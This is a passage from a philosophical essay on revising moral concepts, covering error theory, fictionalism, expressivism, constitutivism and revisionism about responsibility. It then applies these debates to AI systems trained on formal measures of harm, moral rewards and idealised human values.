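Chemists stopped talking about phlogiston when they found that it didn't exist. Error theorists could likewise abandon moral thought, and a few, such as Richard Garner, recommend this. Most don't, because they think moral thought helps people cooperate and control themselves. The remaining options are to keep the faulty concept along with its false beliefs, to reform it, or to replace it.

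Jonas Olson recommends retaining it. On the ward, the nurse would believe that telling the brother is wrong, but she would disbelieve it when discussing philosophy. Svoboda (2015), in *Why Moral Error Theorists Should Become Revisionary Moral Expressivists*, doubts that a belief can move someone who takes it to be false. Olson answers that the belief reminds her how much she dislikes betraying people. But Svoboda points out that the dislike is then what moves her, so the belief seems superfluous.

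Joyce recommends fictionalism, on which people keep speaking and thinking in moral terms but stop believing what they think. He compares the attitude to being absorbed in a film. Suppose the brother has asked about the diagnosis four times in one night, and the nurse knows that he will leave her alone if she tells him. In the long run she wants to be someone patients can trust, but at four in the morning that aim barely motivates her. The thought that telling him would simply be wrong ends her deliberation. Joyce thinks that this protection against weakness of will is one of the main benefits of moral thought, and that a thought can provide it without being a belief.

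This works only if the thought keeps its force when she is tempted. Morris (2025), reviewing Joyce's 2024 book *Morality*, finds a possible inconsistency. Joyce wants the fictionalist to treat her principles as final and not question them, but also to know that she adopted them because they are useful and that she may adjust them when they stop being useful. If the nurse remembers this at four in the morning, she may well decide to adjust one. Joyce stresses that the fictionalist decided to think this way long ago and that it has since become a habit. Such habits can be strong, as the trainee's alarm about cake shows. But someone absorbed in a film will usually remember that it is a film when the building catches fire, and when the nurse is tempted, she has the most to gain from remembering that she may adjust her principles.

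Joyce also assumes that moral thinking does more good than harm. Morris questions this, citing a study in which Lazar Stankov and Jihyun Lee compared attitudes across countries. People were less favourable to violence than average in eight of the ten countries that put the least emphasis on morality in daily life, and more favourable in seven of the ten that put the most emphasis on it. This is weak evidence that morality causes violence, because living among violent people might make someone care more about morality. Morris claims only that defenders of morality can't take its benefits for granted.

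Lenman raises a more basic dilemma for the fictionalist, whose reasons for pretending are either real or part of the pretence. If they are part of the pretence, nobody has any reason to pretend. If they are real, they already explain why it is important to live by certain rules, and people can follow those rules for the same reasons without pretending.

Joyce answers the second half of this by arguing that a pretence can be useful to someone who has good reasons but responds to them badly. A man who sets his watch five minutes fast has a real reason to be punctual, and the false reading helps him leave on time. The difficulty for this answer is that the watch helps him less once he starts subtracting the five minutes.

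Lenman's other objection is harder to answer. Joyce asks what a group of people who have concluded that moral claims are untrue would do best to adopt, and proposes to decide by weighing benefits and drawbacks. But someone has to decide whose benefits count, and how much. If the hospital chose its moral fiction by adding up preferences, it would first have to decide whether to include those of unconscious patients, which looks like a moral question.

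### Changing what moral words do

In a 2013 paper, Köhler and Michael Ridge proposed a different reform, which they call revolutionary expressivism. They consider what to do if all practical normative judgements are false, including non-moral ones about what it would be sensible to do. In that case, they think, we should start using normative sentences the way expressivists think we already do. If the nurse then said that telling the brother would be wrong, she would only be expressing her opposition to telling him, so she would no longer be making a mistake.

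This explains better than fictionalism what would move a person who knows that the old claims are false. Opposition to an act is already a motive, and it doesn't weaken when she recalls that nothing has the property of wrongness. But it moves only people who oppose the act. If a colleague who doesn't mind betraying patients asks why he should mind, the new language lets the nurse express her opposition again, more forcefully, but adds little else to what she could have said before.

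Köhler and Ridge also need to explain the "should" in their own recommendation. If all practical normative judgements are false, then so is the judgement that we should become expressivists. According to Svoboda, they reply that their "should" concerns only what would let normative talk keep performing its functions, such as helping people deliberate and coordinate. They propose to show that these functions are worth preserving by first adopting the new way of talking and then arguing in its terms. They admit that this is circular but deny that it is viciously so, because all their rivals except the abolitionists also assume that the functions are worth preserving.

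That may be a fair reply to the rivals, but it wouldn't satisfy the nurse. The committee could ask her to adopt a concept that expresses aversion to losing healthy days, and then use that concept to argue that she was right to adopt it. Svoboda avoids this circularity by restricting the error theory to morality. Practical judgements about what serves people's aims can then be true, and Svoboda uses them to recommend an expressivist morality.

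Lewis Williams's *Revolutionary Normative Subjectivism* avoids the problem more radically. Williams accepts that every normative judgement is untrue and makes no claim about what anyone should do. He offers only what he calls recommendations, which are factual statements about what would satisfy a person's desires. He recommends using moral words to report such facts. For example, a nurse who wants moral talk to promote trust would use "wrong" to report that an act is a poor way of promoting trust.

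Williams gives two reasons why this talk would still move people. The words may keep some of their old force, as they do for the trainee. But Williams's main reason is that most listeners will think the speaker means "wrong" in the old sense. Moral language does seem to influence such people. In one study Williams cites, a moral appeal to credit card customers reduced defaults. Williams concedes that speaking this way may be a kind of deception, but suggests that the listeners might not object, since they benefit too.

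Perhaps they wouldn't, but then the motivation transfers to the new concept only because people mistake it for the old one. If everybody on the ward adopted Williams's proposal, and knew that everybody else had, this source of influence would disappear.

### Korsgaard's question as an argument about which concepts to use

Someone who isn't an error theorist may also doubt that we can explain why we should care by appealing to our moral concepts. Suppose the brother is the hospital's largest donor and will have the nurse dismissed if she doesn't tell him. She knows that morality requires her to keep quiet, but asks why she should when it would mean losing her job. Korsgaard calls this the normative question, and thinks a good answer must make sense from the point of view of the person asking it. She argues that realists, who believe in normative facts independent of anyone's practical point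 of view, can't give such an answer. If the nurse is already wondering why she should care about wrongness, assuring her that the act really is wrong won't help.

Korsgaard treats this as an objection to realism. McPherson and Plunkett set out a version of her reasoning to show that it more directly supports something else:

1. People who deliberate face the normative question.
2. So, in deliberation, they ought to use moral concepts that let them answer it in a way they can understand.
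3. If realism is true of our moral concepts, those concepts don't let anyone answer it in that way.

It follows that if realism is true of our moral concepts, we ought not to deliberate with them, but not that realism is false of them. Suppose a hospital ought to have fire alarms that people can hear in the basement, and nobody can hear the old type there. If the hospital has the old type, it ought to replace them, but we can't infer from this that it already has a newer type.

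Korsgaard's own conclusion requires the further premise that our actual concepts do let us answer the question. This premise is about how people think and talk, and McPherson and Plunkett suggest that much of the evidence for it could come from linguistics and psychology. The claim that we ought to use different concepts requires a normative argument instead. The two philosophers call one possible result "revolutionary Kantian constructivism", on which Korsgaard's theory would describe the moral concepts we should adopt, whether or not it describes the ones we have.

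If we can't explain why we should care about the original concept either, a revised concept could have more authority than the original. The nurse has been asking the committee why she should care about healthy days. If she can't explain why she should care about wrongness, she can't object that the committee's concept lacks something hers had. The committee still has to answer her, because a definition that does no worse than a concept nobody can defend has little to recommend it.

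### Agents and shmagents

Korsgaard's own answer to the normative question is a form of constitutivism, the view that the basic norms come from what it is to be an agent. On this view, someone who doesn't hold herself to certain standards isn't really acting, just as someone who isn't trying to win at all is hardly playing chess. If morality is among those standards, the nurse is committed to it whenever she acts.

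Enoch's well-known objection to constitutivism is that someone who is told that agents are committed to morality can still say "so what?" Agents, Enoch writes, "need not care about their qualifications as agents." She might be content to be a shmagent, who does much the same things as an agent but without the commitments that supposedly make those things actions. If she asks why she should be an agent instead, the constitutivist can't just repeat that agents are committed to morality.

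Luca Ferrero and some other constitutivists reply that one can't step outside agency and decide whether to take it up. A chess player can leave the board and consider whether to keep playing. But if the nurse considers whether to be an agent, she is already deliberating, which is something agents do. Anyone who seriously asks Enoch's question has therefore already accepted the standards it was meant to challenge.

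The reply shows that it is odd to pretend to ask from no standpoint, but it is less successful at showing that the standards have authority. People sometimes find that they can't help having an aim and still wonder whether it is worth pursuing, as a man may about his need to impress his father. Even if we can't deliberate without a certain aim, we can still deliberate about whether anything counts in favour of it. The constitutivist would have to show that this question is confused, not just that an agent is asking it.

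McPherson and Plunkett treat Enoch's objection as they treat Korsgaard's argument. If moral concepts ought to let people choose non-arbitrarily, and concepts of which constitutivism is true don't, then we have reason to look for other concepts if constitutivism is true of ours. But our concepts might be arbitrary in the way Enoch complains of. He would have to show that they aren't in order to refute constitutivism as an account of what we now think.

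Enoch favours non-naturalism, on which moral facts are fundamentally different in kind from the facts scientists study. If he is right about arbitrariness but wrong about our present concepts, we might adopt new concepts about such facts. McPherson and Plunkett add that this could console Derek Parfit, who said that his life's work would have been wasted if certain rival theories were true. Even if nobody had yet been talking about the facts that interested him, he might have been describing what people should talk about, provided that such facts exist.

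### Judging concepts without authoritative norms

Both reinterpreted arguments have a premise about which concepts people ought to use, and this "ought" needs some authority too. McPherson and Plunkett observe that one could assess concepts by the rules of a child's treehouse club, but hardly anybody would care about the result. If judging concepts is to be a serious inquiry, it seems we should use authoritative norms, or at least norms whose use an authoritative norm endorses.

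But some philosophers deny that there are any reasons. Bart Streumer defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about what would be prudent or would serve one's own aims. Someone who accepts this theory can't say that we have reason to keep, reform or drop moral concepts. They can't use Queloz's argument from people's concerns either, because they deny that a concern gives anyone a reason. Introducing a better concept of authority wouldn't help, because on their view nothing would fit it, just as nothing played the role in burning that chemists introduced "phlogiston" to pick out.

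McPherson and Plunkett see two options for her. She could keep using authoritative concepts while believing they apply to nothing, but it would be strange to reform people's concepts on the basis of claims she thinks are false. Or she could accept that there are many norms for judging concepts and none has authority over the rest. The best she could then say for a norm might be that using it is correct by its own standard. McPherson and Plunkett call both options "relatively bleak" and hope to avoid them, but they don't claim to have shown that we can.

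Williams is more optimistic, and thinks it would be odd for someone to see that an action would satisfy her desires and then refuse to take it unless she also had a normative reason. That is probably right as a prediction of how people would behave. A nurse who no longer believed in normative reasons would very likely still keep her patient's secret, because she likes him. But she couldn't tell the committee that it had made a mistake, only that it wanted something she didn't.

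### Responsibility without the old freedom

Error theory concerns the whole of morality, but a concept can also fail in one part while the rest is worth saving. In *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, Jaquet (2025) reports that Joyce's 2024 book argues that there are no moral facts because they would require moral responsibility. Jaquet finds this and Joyce's other arguments for error theory unpersuasive. Manuel Vargas offers a way to keep responsibility even if people are wrong about what it involves.

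Suppose a second nurse, irritated after a long shift, does tell the brother, knowing that the patient had forbidden it. Her colleagues blame her, and the hospital suspends her for a month without pay. Many people would say she deserves this simply because of what she did, whether or not any good comes of it. Philosophers call this basic desert. Many would also say she deserves it only if she could have kept quiet, and they may mean that everything before that moment, including the state of her brain, did not settle what she would do. Vargas thinks that ordinary thinking about responsibility includes a commitment to this kind of freedom, and that we have no good scientific grounds for believing we have it.

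Vargas (2013) argues in *Building Better Beings* that no theory can give us everything we want from responsibility and free will, but that we can still justify holding people responsible, including blame and judgements of desert, rather than give it up. He calls this revisionism. According to *Building a better theory of responsibility*, Vargas justifies these practices by their success in fostering a valuable kind of agency throughout the community, namely sensitivity to moral considerations. On his account, someone is responsible for an act if, in the circumstances, she was able to notice the relevant considerations and respond to them.

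On this account the staff may blame the second nurse, who knew what she was doing and could respond to a patient's wishes even when she was tired, but not a delirious patient who shouts his neighbour's diagnosis across the ward. So the revised concept supports much the same verdicts as the old one in ordinary cases, without requiring a freedom that nobody has.

But the reasons for those verdicts have changed. If the second nurse were retiring the next day and only one colleague ever found out, nobody would learn anything from blaming her. If she has basic desert, that is still a reason to blame her. Vargas can also call her blameworthy, because he justifies the practice of blaming as a whole and not each use of it. But this leaves a gap like the one in Queloz's account of useful concepts. Even if it is useful for a community to treat such people as deserving blame, it doesn't follow that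 she deserves it.

The gap is easier to accept for blame than for punishment. A colleague who reproaches the nurse tells her that she wronged someone, which is true whatever kind of freedom she had, and invites her to do better. The suspension costs her a month's pay. There was always a reason not to do that to somebody, and desert was supposed to defeat it. That reason doesn't come from the concept of responsibility, so it remains when the concept is revised. If the hospital now says that suspensions make staff more careful with secrets, she may complain that it is using her to educate other people. Kantians, who hold that we must never treat anyone merely as a means, will take the complaint seriously.

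Vargas could answer that she belongs to the community whose moral sensitivity the practice protects, and that she benefits when other people have that sensitivity. This is a respectable argument for moderate penalties with a fair procedure. It doesn't support making a wrongdoer suffer just because he deserves it, so a prison sentence whose severity depended on that idea would lose its justification. The revised concept therefore justifies a good deal of blame and some punishment, though for different reasons, but not the harshest punishment people used to think they could justify.

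Critics object that Vargas has changed the subject. If basic desert is central to what people mean by responsibility, they argue, he has shown that something else is worth having and given it the old name. He replies that people have often given up cherished beliefs about a thing without concluding that it doesn't exist. People who learned that whales aren't fish, for example, went on believing in whales. He adds that revising our idea of responsibility departs less from ordinary thinking than abolishing responsibility would.

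The reply shows that giving up a central belief needn't change the subject, but sometimes it does. When people stopped believing that anyone could cast spells, they concluded that there were no witches, rather than that witches were women without magical powers. Whether responsibility is more like whales or witches depends on how much of what mattered about it survives the revision.

McPherson and Plunkett (2020) help Vargas here by pointing out, in *Conceptual Ethics and the Methodology of Normative Inquiry*, that an ordinary concept may include elements its users don't care about on a given occasion. Perhaps playfulness is part of the concept of flirting, but two people who wonder whether they are flirting may only want to know whether there is romantic interest between them. Similarly, the patient who asks whether the second nurse was responsible may want to know whether she understood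 his request and disregarded it. Vargas's concept can answer that question, and the patient probably isn't asking about the state of her brain. But a patient who wants her to suffer for it, and asks whether she deserves to, is asking about the part of the concept that Vargas gave up.

Vargas replaces the problem of finding out whether anyone is free with the problem of designing a useful concept of free will. McPherson and Plunkett (2022), in *Normative standards and the epistemology of conceptual ethics*, use the example of free will to argue against optimism that the second kind of problem is easier. Deciding which concept is good to use is a normative inquiry, with all the usual difficulties. In the second nurse's case, the hospital no longer has to investigate whether her brain left her any alternative, but it does have to decide whether keeping other people's secrets safe is a good enough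 reason to take a month's pay from someone who, in the old sense, may not deserve to lose it.

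## AI systems built to optimise a reformulated value

Suppose the hospital buys an AI system that recommends treatments, and its developers train it to minimise the number of lost healthy days. They might use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favour those that earn the most. The nurse asked why she should care about healthy days, but training the system doesn't require an answer. The developers choose the reward, and training fits the system's behaviour to it. They could have used the same method to train it on the insurer's definition of harm, or on an arbitrary measure such as the number of patients discharged on a Tuesday.

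Because training is imperfect, an AI system may pursue something slightly different from what its reward measures. Better engineering might fix this, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to want what the reward measures. Patients who take the drugs a system recommends, and the doctors who prescribe them, can still ask for such a reason.

### A formula for harm

The committee's definition is crude, and researchers have proposed better ones that a computer can use. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) offered an early one in *Counterfactual harm*, based on the counterfactual comparative account. Their first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments give 80% survival, so a system that measures only survival rates them equally.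 Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

Their definition needs a default action to compare with, such as giving no treatment. If we leave out background facts about the patient, the harm that an action a does when it leads to outcome y is:

h(a, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, y) × max(0, U(d, y′) − U(a, y))

Here d is the default action, and the sum runs over every outcome y′ the patient might have had under it. P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened, and U measures how good a result is for the patient. For each y′, the formula counts how much better the patient would have fared under the default, or zero if they would have fared worse. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

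Let U be 1 if the patient lives and 0 if he dies. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, and its expected harm is 0.1.

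They define benefit in the mirror-image way. Treatment 1 saves 30% of patients from a death they would otherwise have suffered, and treatment 2 saves 40%. In general, an action's advantage over the default in expected utility equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm, which comes to 0.3 for both treatments. A system that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues replace U with a penalised utility:

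V = U − λh

The number λ represents how averse the system is to causing harm. If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the system chooses treatment 1.

Penalising harm has a different effect from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, Alice has made a risky investment and asks an AI assistant to manage it. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to twenty, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by twenty and may ruin her. One that penalises variation in her return never makes the trade, and if it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. This assistant doesn't distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. An assistant that penalises harm heavily enough makes the trade.

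Richens and colleagues then applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model, fitted by other researchers to randomised trial results, that predicts how much a given daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Because harm rose steeply near the top of the range, a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

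That trade-off looks excellent, but it relies on a narrow meaning of "harm". Utility in the model is only the reduction in symptoms, so the drug counts as harming a patient only if his symptoms turn out worse than they would have been without it. Making him too restless to sit through a meal doesn't count unless it affects his symptom score. A doctor has good reason to be interested in the result, but it doesn't estimate how much harm the drug does in the sense her patients would care about.

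Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the actual outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under fairly weak conditions, for any such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a system pursuing that objective will do needless harm, even if its developers retrain it. They call harm needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good for the person on average. They conclude that safe systems have to reason about what would have happened otherwise. This follows if we accept their definition of harm, but the proof assumes that definition and so gives a sceptic no reason to accept it.

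### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a different definition. It uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an act harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for her than the default level; and
2. the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their account of causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed when we ask what would have happened. In the alley case, the second man never touched the debtor. If we hold that fixed and remove the first man's blow, the debtor's arm would not have been broken, so the first man harmed him.

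In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the three authors turn this into a measure and apply it to the two treatments.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Both definitions favour treatment 1, but they disagree about whether it harms anyone. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with all the alternatives at once, including the other treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five (16% of all patients) would have lived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, presumably because it causes their deaths even when the disease would have killed them later.

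Richens and colleagues reply that people don't normally judge medicines this way. If a drug works less well than another for some patients, we say it benefits them less, and we call it harmful only if they would have done better with no treatment. That is a fair description of how doctors talk about drugs, but it may not help the widow of a man who died after treatment 1. She knows that another drug might have saved him, and she may also know that his doctor couldn't have known he would respond to one and not the other. Once she knows both, it is hard to see what she would learn from hearing whether he was among the 16%.

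Both definitions also require someone to choose a default action. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction to it that is far worse than his illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula implies that the doctor did not harm him, though she clearly did. Richens and colleagues answer that the formula only compares actions, and that no action is worse than itself. They leave the default to the person using the formula, who should choose "no treatment" to find out whether the drug hurt the patient, or "follow the guidelines" to find out whether the doctor was negligent.

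Beckers and colleagues likewise accept that reasonable people can disagree about the default level. They think that an American customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter, who relies on tips, but that a customer in a country where nobody expects a tip doesn't. They count this flexibility as an advantage, and it does make the definition fit more of what people say about harm. But it also means that whoever sets the default has already decided much of what counts as harm, and the patient may have had no say in it.

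The list of alternatives matters just as much. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and steers into the safety fence, injuring its owner, Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer had given the car only these two options, because its standard allows a driver ten seconds to take over and the crash was eight seconds away. Bob says he would have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. Beckers and colleagues can express each side's view by including or excluding the option of alerting Bob, but they don't claim this resolves the dispute.

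### Whether a patient or a doctor should accept the verdict

A patient choosing between the two treatments has an 80% chance of surviving either way, so he might reasonably not mind which one he gets. His doctor has more reason to mind, because treatment 2 sometimes kills people who would have recovered by themselves, and many people think the reasons against killing someone are stronger than those for saving someone. So the formula may draw a doctor's attention to something that matters to her, even if her patients are indifferent to it.

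Their interests may also conflict. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that more people will in general die when policy-makers optimise this sort of utility. Suppose chemists improve treatment 2 so that it cures 82% of patients and kills 18%. Its expected harm is now 0.09, and with λ at 1 it scores 0.73. The system still recommends treatment 1, which scores 0.8, so two more patients in every hundred die. Those patients would be unlikely to agree that preventing the doctor from causing harm was worth their deaths.

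λ sets how many more deaths from disease are acceptable in exchange for this reluctance to kill, but the formula doesn't determine what λ should be. A defender could say that patients want doctors who are reluctant to kill and would accept a few more deaths from disease to have them, and perhaps they would if the number was small. Richens and colleagues justify the large λ in the aripiprazole experiment by saying that medicine requires benefits to exceed harms by a wide margin. This appeals to what doctors and patients already accept, which is the right kind of argument, but each use of the formula would need its own.

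Some supporters of counterfactual definitions of harm think that medical ethics and the law already support them, because doctors promise to do no harm and courts ask whether a patient would have been well "but for" what the doctor did. Sarvet and Stensrud doubt both claims. They contrast counterfactual harm with interventionist harm, which a treatment does if patients with the same relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. Doctors often have to choose between two accepted treatments with equal average results. Some patients will die under one who would have lived under the other, but a doctor who chooses either has taken due care. On one reading of the legal "but for" rule, a doctor is liable only if it was certain, at the time of treatment, that the patient would do badly with the treatment and well without it. Both definitions class such a treatment as harmful,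 so the rule doesn't favour either.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) adds a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether there is harm. It concludes that people who favour either kind will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The improved version of treatment 2 is presumably controversial, since the dispute there is about whether harm deserves any extra weight.

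### What the data cannot settle

Nobody can both take a drug and not take it, so no trial can show directly which patients would have lived without it. A trial of treatment 2 would show that 20% of treated patients die and that 50% of untreated patients live. Given those results, the share of patients harmed could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone the treatment kills would have died anyway, to 20%, if all of them would have lived. The 10% figure for harm depends on the assumption that the allergy and natural recovery are unrelated.

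*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) proposes a method with the same difficulty. The method subtracts from each outcome a penalty proportional to the harm rate, then runs a standard learning algorithm on the adjusted outcomes. The harm rate is the probability that a patient does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each choose between surgery and medication at two stages. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients half the time. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total only to 29 and halves the harm rate.

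To estimate the harm rate from real data, Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation between a patient's result under one treatment and the result he would have had under the other. Suppose surgery gives results one point better than medication on average, and results under each treatment have a standard deviation of two points. Their formula then gives a harm rate of about 36% if the two results are uncorrelated and about 13% if the correlation is 0.9. We can't tell from the data which correlation is right. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions change. But a patient who asks how likely surgery is to harm him may have to accept an answer that depends on an assumption nobody can check.

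This difficulty can also affect which harms a system's objective includes. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) discusses a judge who must decide whether to release, supervise or detain someone after an arrest. A lenient decision may lead to a crime that harms the public, and a strict one may impose needless restrictions on the arrested person. Data can identify the part of the loss that concerns the arrested person but not the extra penalty for harm to the public. That penalty therefore has to be left out before the loss can be estimated, but this doesn't show that the public's safety matters any less.

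Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, criticise the practice of counting how many people a treatment harms. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis:

- Without treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent disease.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with some side effects, and the other half develop a form of the disease that resists even strong drugs.
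- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop a form that resists weak drugs.

Suppose a hospital switches to a new option whenever the switch would help at least as many patients as it would harm. It will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so it will then switch back to no treatment. The ranking is circular because the rule treats being saved from death and being spared some nausea as equal benefits.

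The formula of Richens and colleagues avoids this as long as the default stays the same, because it accounts for the size of each loss and gives every option a single score. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which also rules out circular rankings. But they show that the three options can come out in any order depending on the numbers assigned to the six possible outcomes, even if the outcomes themselves stay in the same order from worst to best. So before anyone can calculate which treatment is best, somebody has to decide how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one, and the patients who will have to live with the infection surely have views on that.

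*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies these definitions to an AI system's internal model of the world, so an action's harm depends on what the system expects to happen. This is useful for asking whether a system would choose an action it predicts to be harmful. But if its model omits allergies, it could choose treatment 2 without the choice counting as harmful, and the allergic patients would still die.

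In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) suggest a procedure for justifying such measures. The designer first asks why it is valuable to have the concept, then uses the answer to choose a more specific conception of it for the setting, and only then looks for a metric. They discuss a system that decides who gets a loan. One could call it fair if it approves the same proportion of applicants from each group, or if it makes a certain kind of error equally often in each. In simulations by other researchers, requiring equal approval rates sometimes left the disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members took on loans they couldn't repay. If part of the point of fairness in lending is to protect people's financial position, this result counts against using equal approval rates as the metric.

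The procedure at least makes the designer give a reason that a borrower could understand. The hospital's committee had so little to tell the nurse because it started with the metric. But the procedure depends mostly on its first step, which is ordinary moral argument about what the concept of fairness or harm is for.

### What a "moral" reward represents

A developer may simply call part of the reward "moral" and train the system to maximise it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what that part of the reward could represent. They distinguish several kinds of normative concept. Goodness, badness and reasons come in degrees, while rightness and wrongness don't. Reasons count for or against an action without settling whether to do it.

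Knoks and Slavkovik think a reward can't represent rightness, because rewards come in degrees. It could represent how good an action is, or the strength of a reason for doing it. Rightness depends instead on the system's policy, which is its rule for what to do in every situation. An action is morally right, relative to the moral reward, if it belongs to a policy that earns the most of that reward over time.

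Knoks and Slavkovik find a problem with both interpretations. A single number can represent only one kind of moral reason, or only one respect in which an action can be good. When the nurse considers telling the brother, the patient's request counts against it and the brother's ability to help counts in favour. If a system's reward for telling him is 2, this might mean that one modest reason favours telling him, or that a very strong reason narrowly outweighs another. The difference affects what somebody should do afterwards, because there is something to apologise for only in the second case. It also affects what the patient can learn if he asks why the system recommended telling his brother. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that the system can justify its decision only by saying that it maximised the reward, which is uninformative.

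Richens and colleagues' penalised utility looks better in this respect, because its designers can inspect the utility U and the harm penalty λh separately. But the system acts on the two combined, with the same λ in every case.

Knoks and Slavkovik examine three existing approaches. In the first, by Abel and colleagues, a system isn't told whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, but it can ask a companion. The "true" ethical utility function gives a reward of 1 for baking the cake in one possible state and 3 for killing three people in the other. The system learns to ask first and then do whatever earns the reward. Abel and colleagues call this sensible, but Knoks and Slavkovik point out that it implies killing three people is the morally right thing to do in the second state.

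The example may be a joke, but it illustrates well Foot's point about silly rules. The system perfectly follows a standard that applies whatever anyone wants, but neither this nor the reward's label, "morality", gives anyone a reason to kill three people.

In the second approach, Noothigattu and colleagues trained a system to play *Pac-Man* without eating ghosts. The system learned from demonstrations and switched between two policies. The "ethical" policy had learned from rewards that combined points for playing well with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this setup provides no separate moral standard for calling any of the system's behaviour moral.

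They prefer the third approach, in which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give a system a separate reward for each value and rank the values by importance. The system satisfies the most important value as far as it can before it considers the next. Different rewards can then stand for different moral reasons. But the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas the relative importance of moral reasons seems to vary. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but a promise can matter more than a small improvement in someone else's welfare.

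These conditions help specify what a reward would have to be like to represent moral reasons, but a developer who met them all might still have chosen the wrong reasons. For example, the committee could reward healthy days separately, let their importance vary with the circumstances, and have the system mention them whenever it explained itself, but the nurse would still want to know why nobody had included the patient's request.

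### Letting idealised people decide

Developers might avoid choosing the reasons by training a system to do what people would want if they were better informed. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. The proposal resembles Railton's idealised adviser, except that it covers everyone at once and a machine would act on the advice.

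In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If we know this, we can serve Fred better by giving him box B. Fred wants the diamond, so hardly anyone would ask why he should care what he would have chosen with better information.

Yudkowsky recognised that other cases are harder. He used "distance" for how difficult it would be to explain to someone why her extrapolated self wants what it does. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, her present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

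In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone should treat an idealised self as an authority. One could idealise a person in many ways, for instance by giving her more facts, more intelligence or more years to reflect. If the resulting versions of her disagreed, she would have only her present values to help her decide which to trust. Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about her true values for the right procedure to reveal, so at some point she may have to choose what to care about rather than discover it.

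Even if we could answer Enoch's complaint that idealising people is ad hoc, the choice of procedure might determine the result. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this difficulty, as he wanted the machine to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. That lets people's values guide the procedure, but it doesn't help if different starting points would lead them to endorse different procedures.

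Suppose an AI system tells the nurse that her idealised self would pass on diagnoses to patients' families. If she asked what her idealised self had learned, the system might answer that patients whose families know about their illness recover much better, and that nearly all of them are later glad their families were told. Like Lonnie's dehydration, those would be reasons in their own right, and she could weigh them against the patient's request. If the system could only tell her that she wouldn't understand the explanation, she might still have some reason to defer, as people defer to a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. But people trust doctors partly because they can see whether patients get better. If her idealised self were far removed from her, she would have no similar way to tell whether it had become wiser or had just come to want something else.

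Another problem arises when the wishes are other people's. The patient asked the nurse to keep his secret. Even if humanity as a whole, given enough time to think, would want her to tell his brother, the patient can still ask why that should override his request. A good answer would have to include the reasons that persuaded everybody.

### Documents that leave the words undefined

Developers of the best-known AI models also describe in ordinary language how they want the models to behave, and use these descriptions in training. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that by words such as "good" and "ethical" it generally means whatever they ordinarily mean. It doesn't try to settle whether ordinary ethical talk refers to anything objective. It lists several considerations for the model to weigh when judging harm, including how likely and how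 severe the harm would be, whether the person affected has consented, and how much difference the model's own action would make. The last of these resembles the counterfactual comparison, but the constitution doesn't define harm by it or by any other formula.
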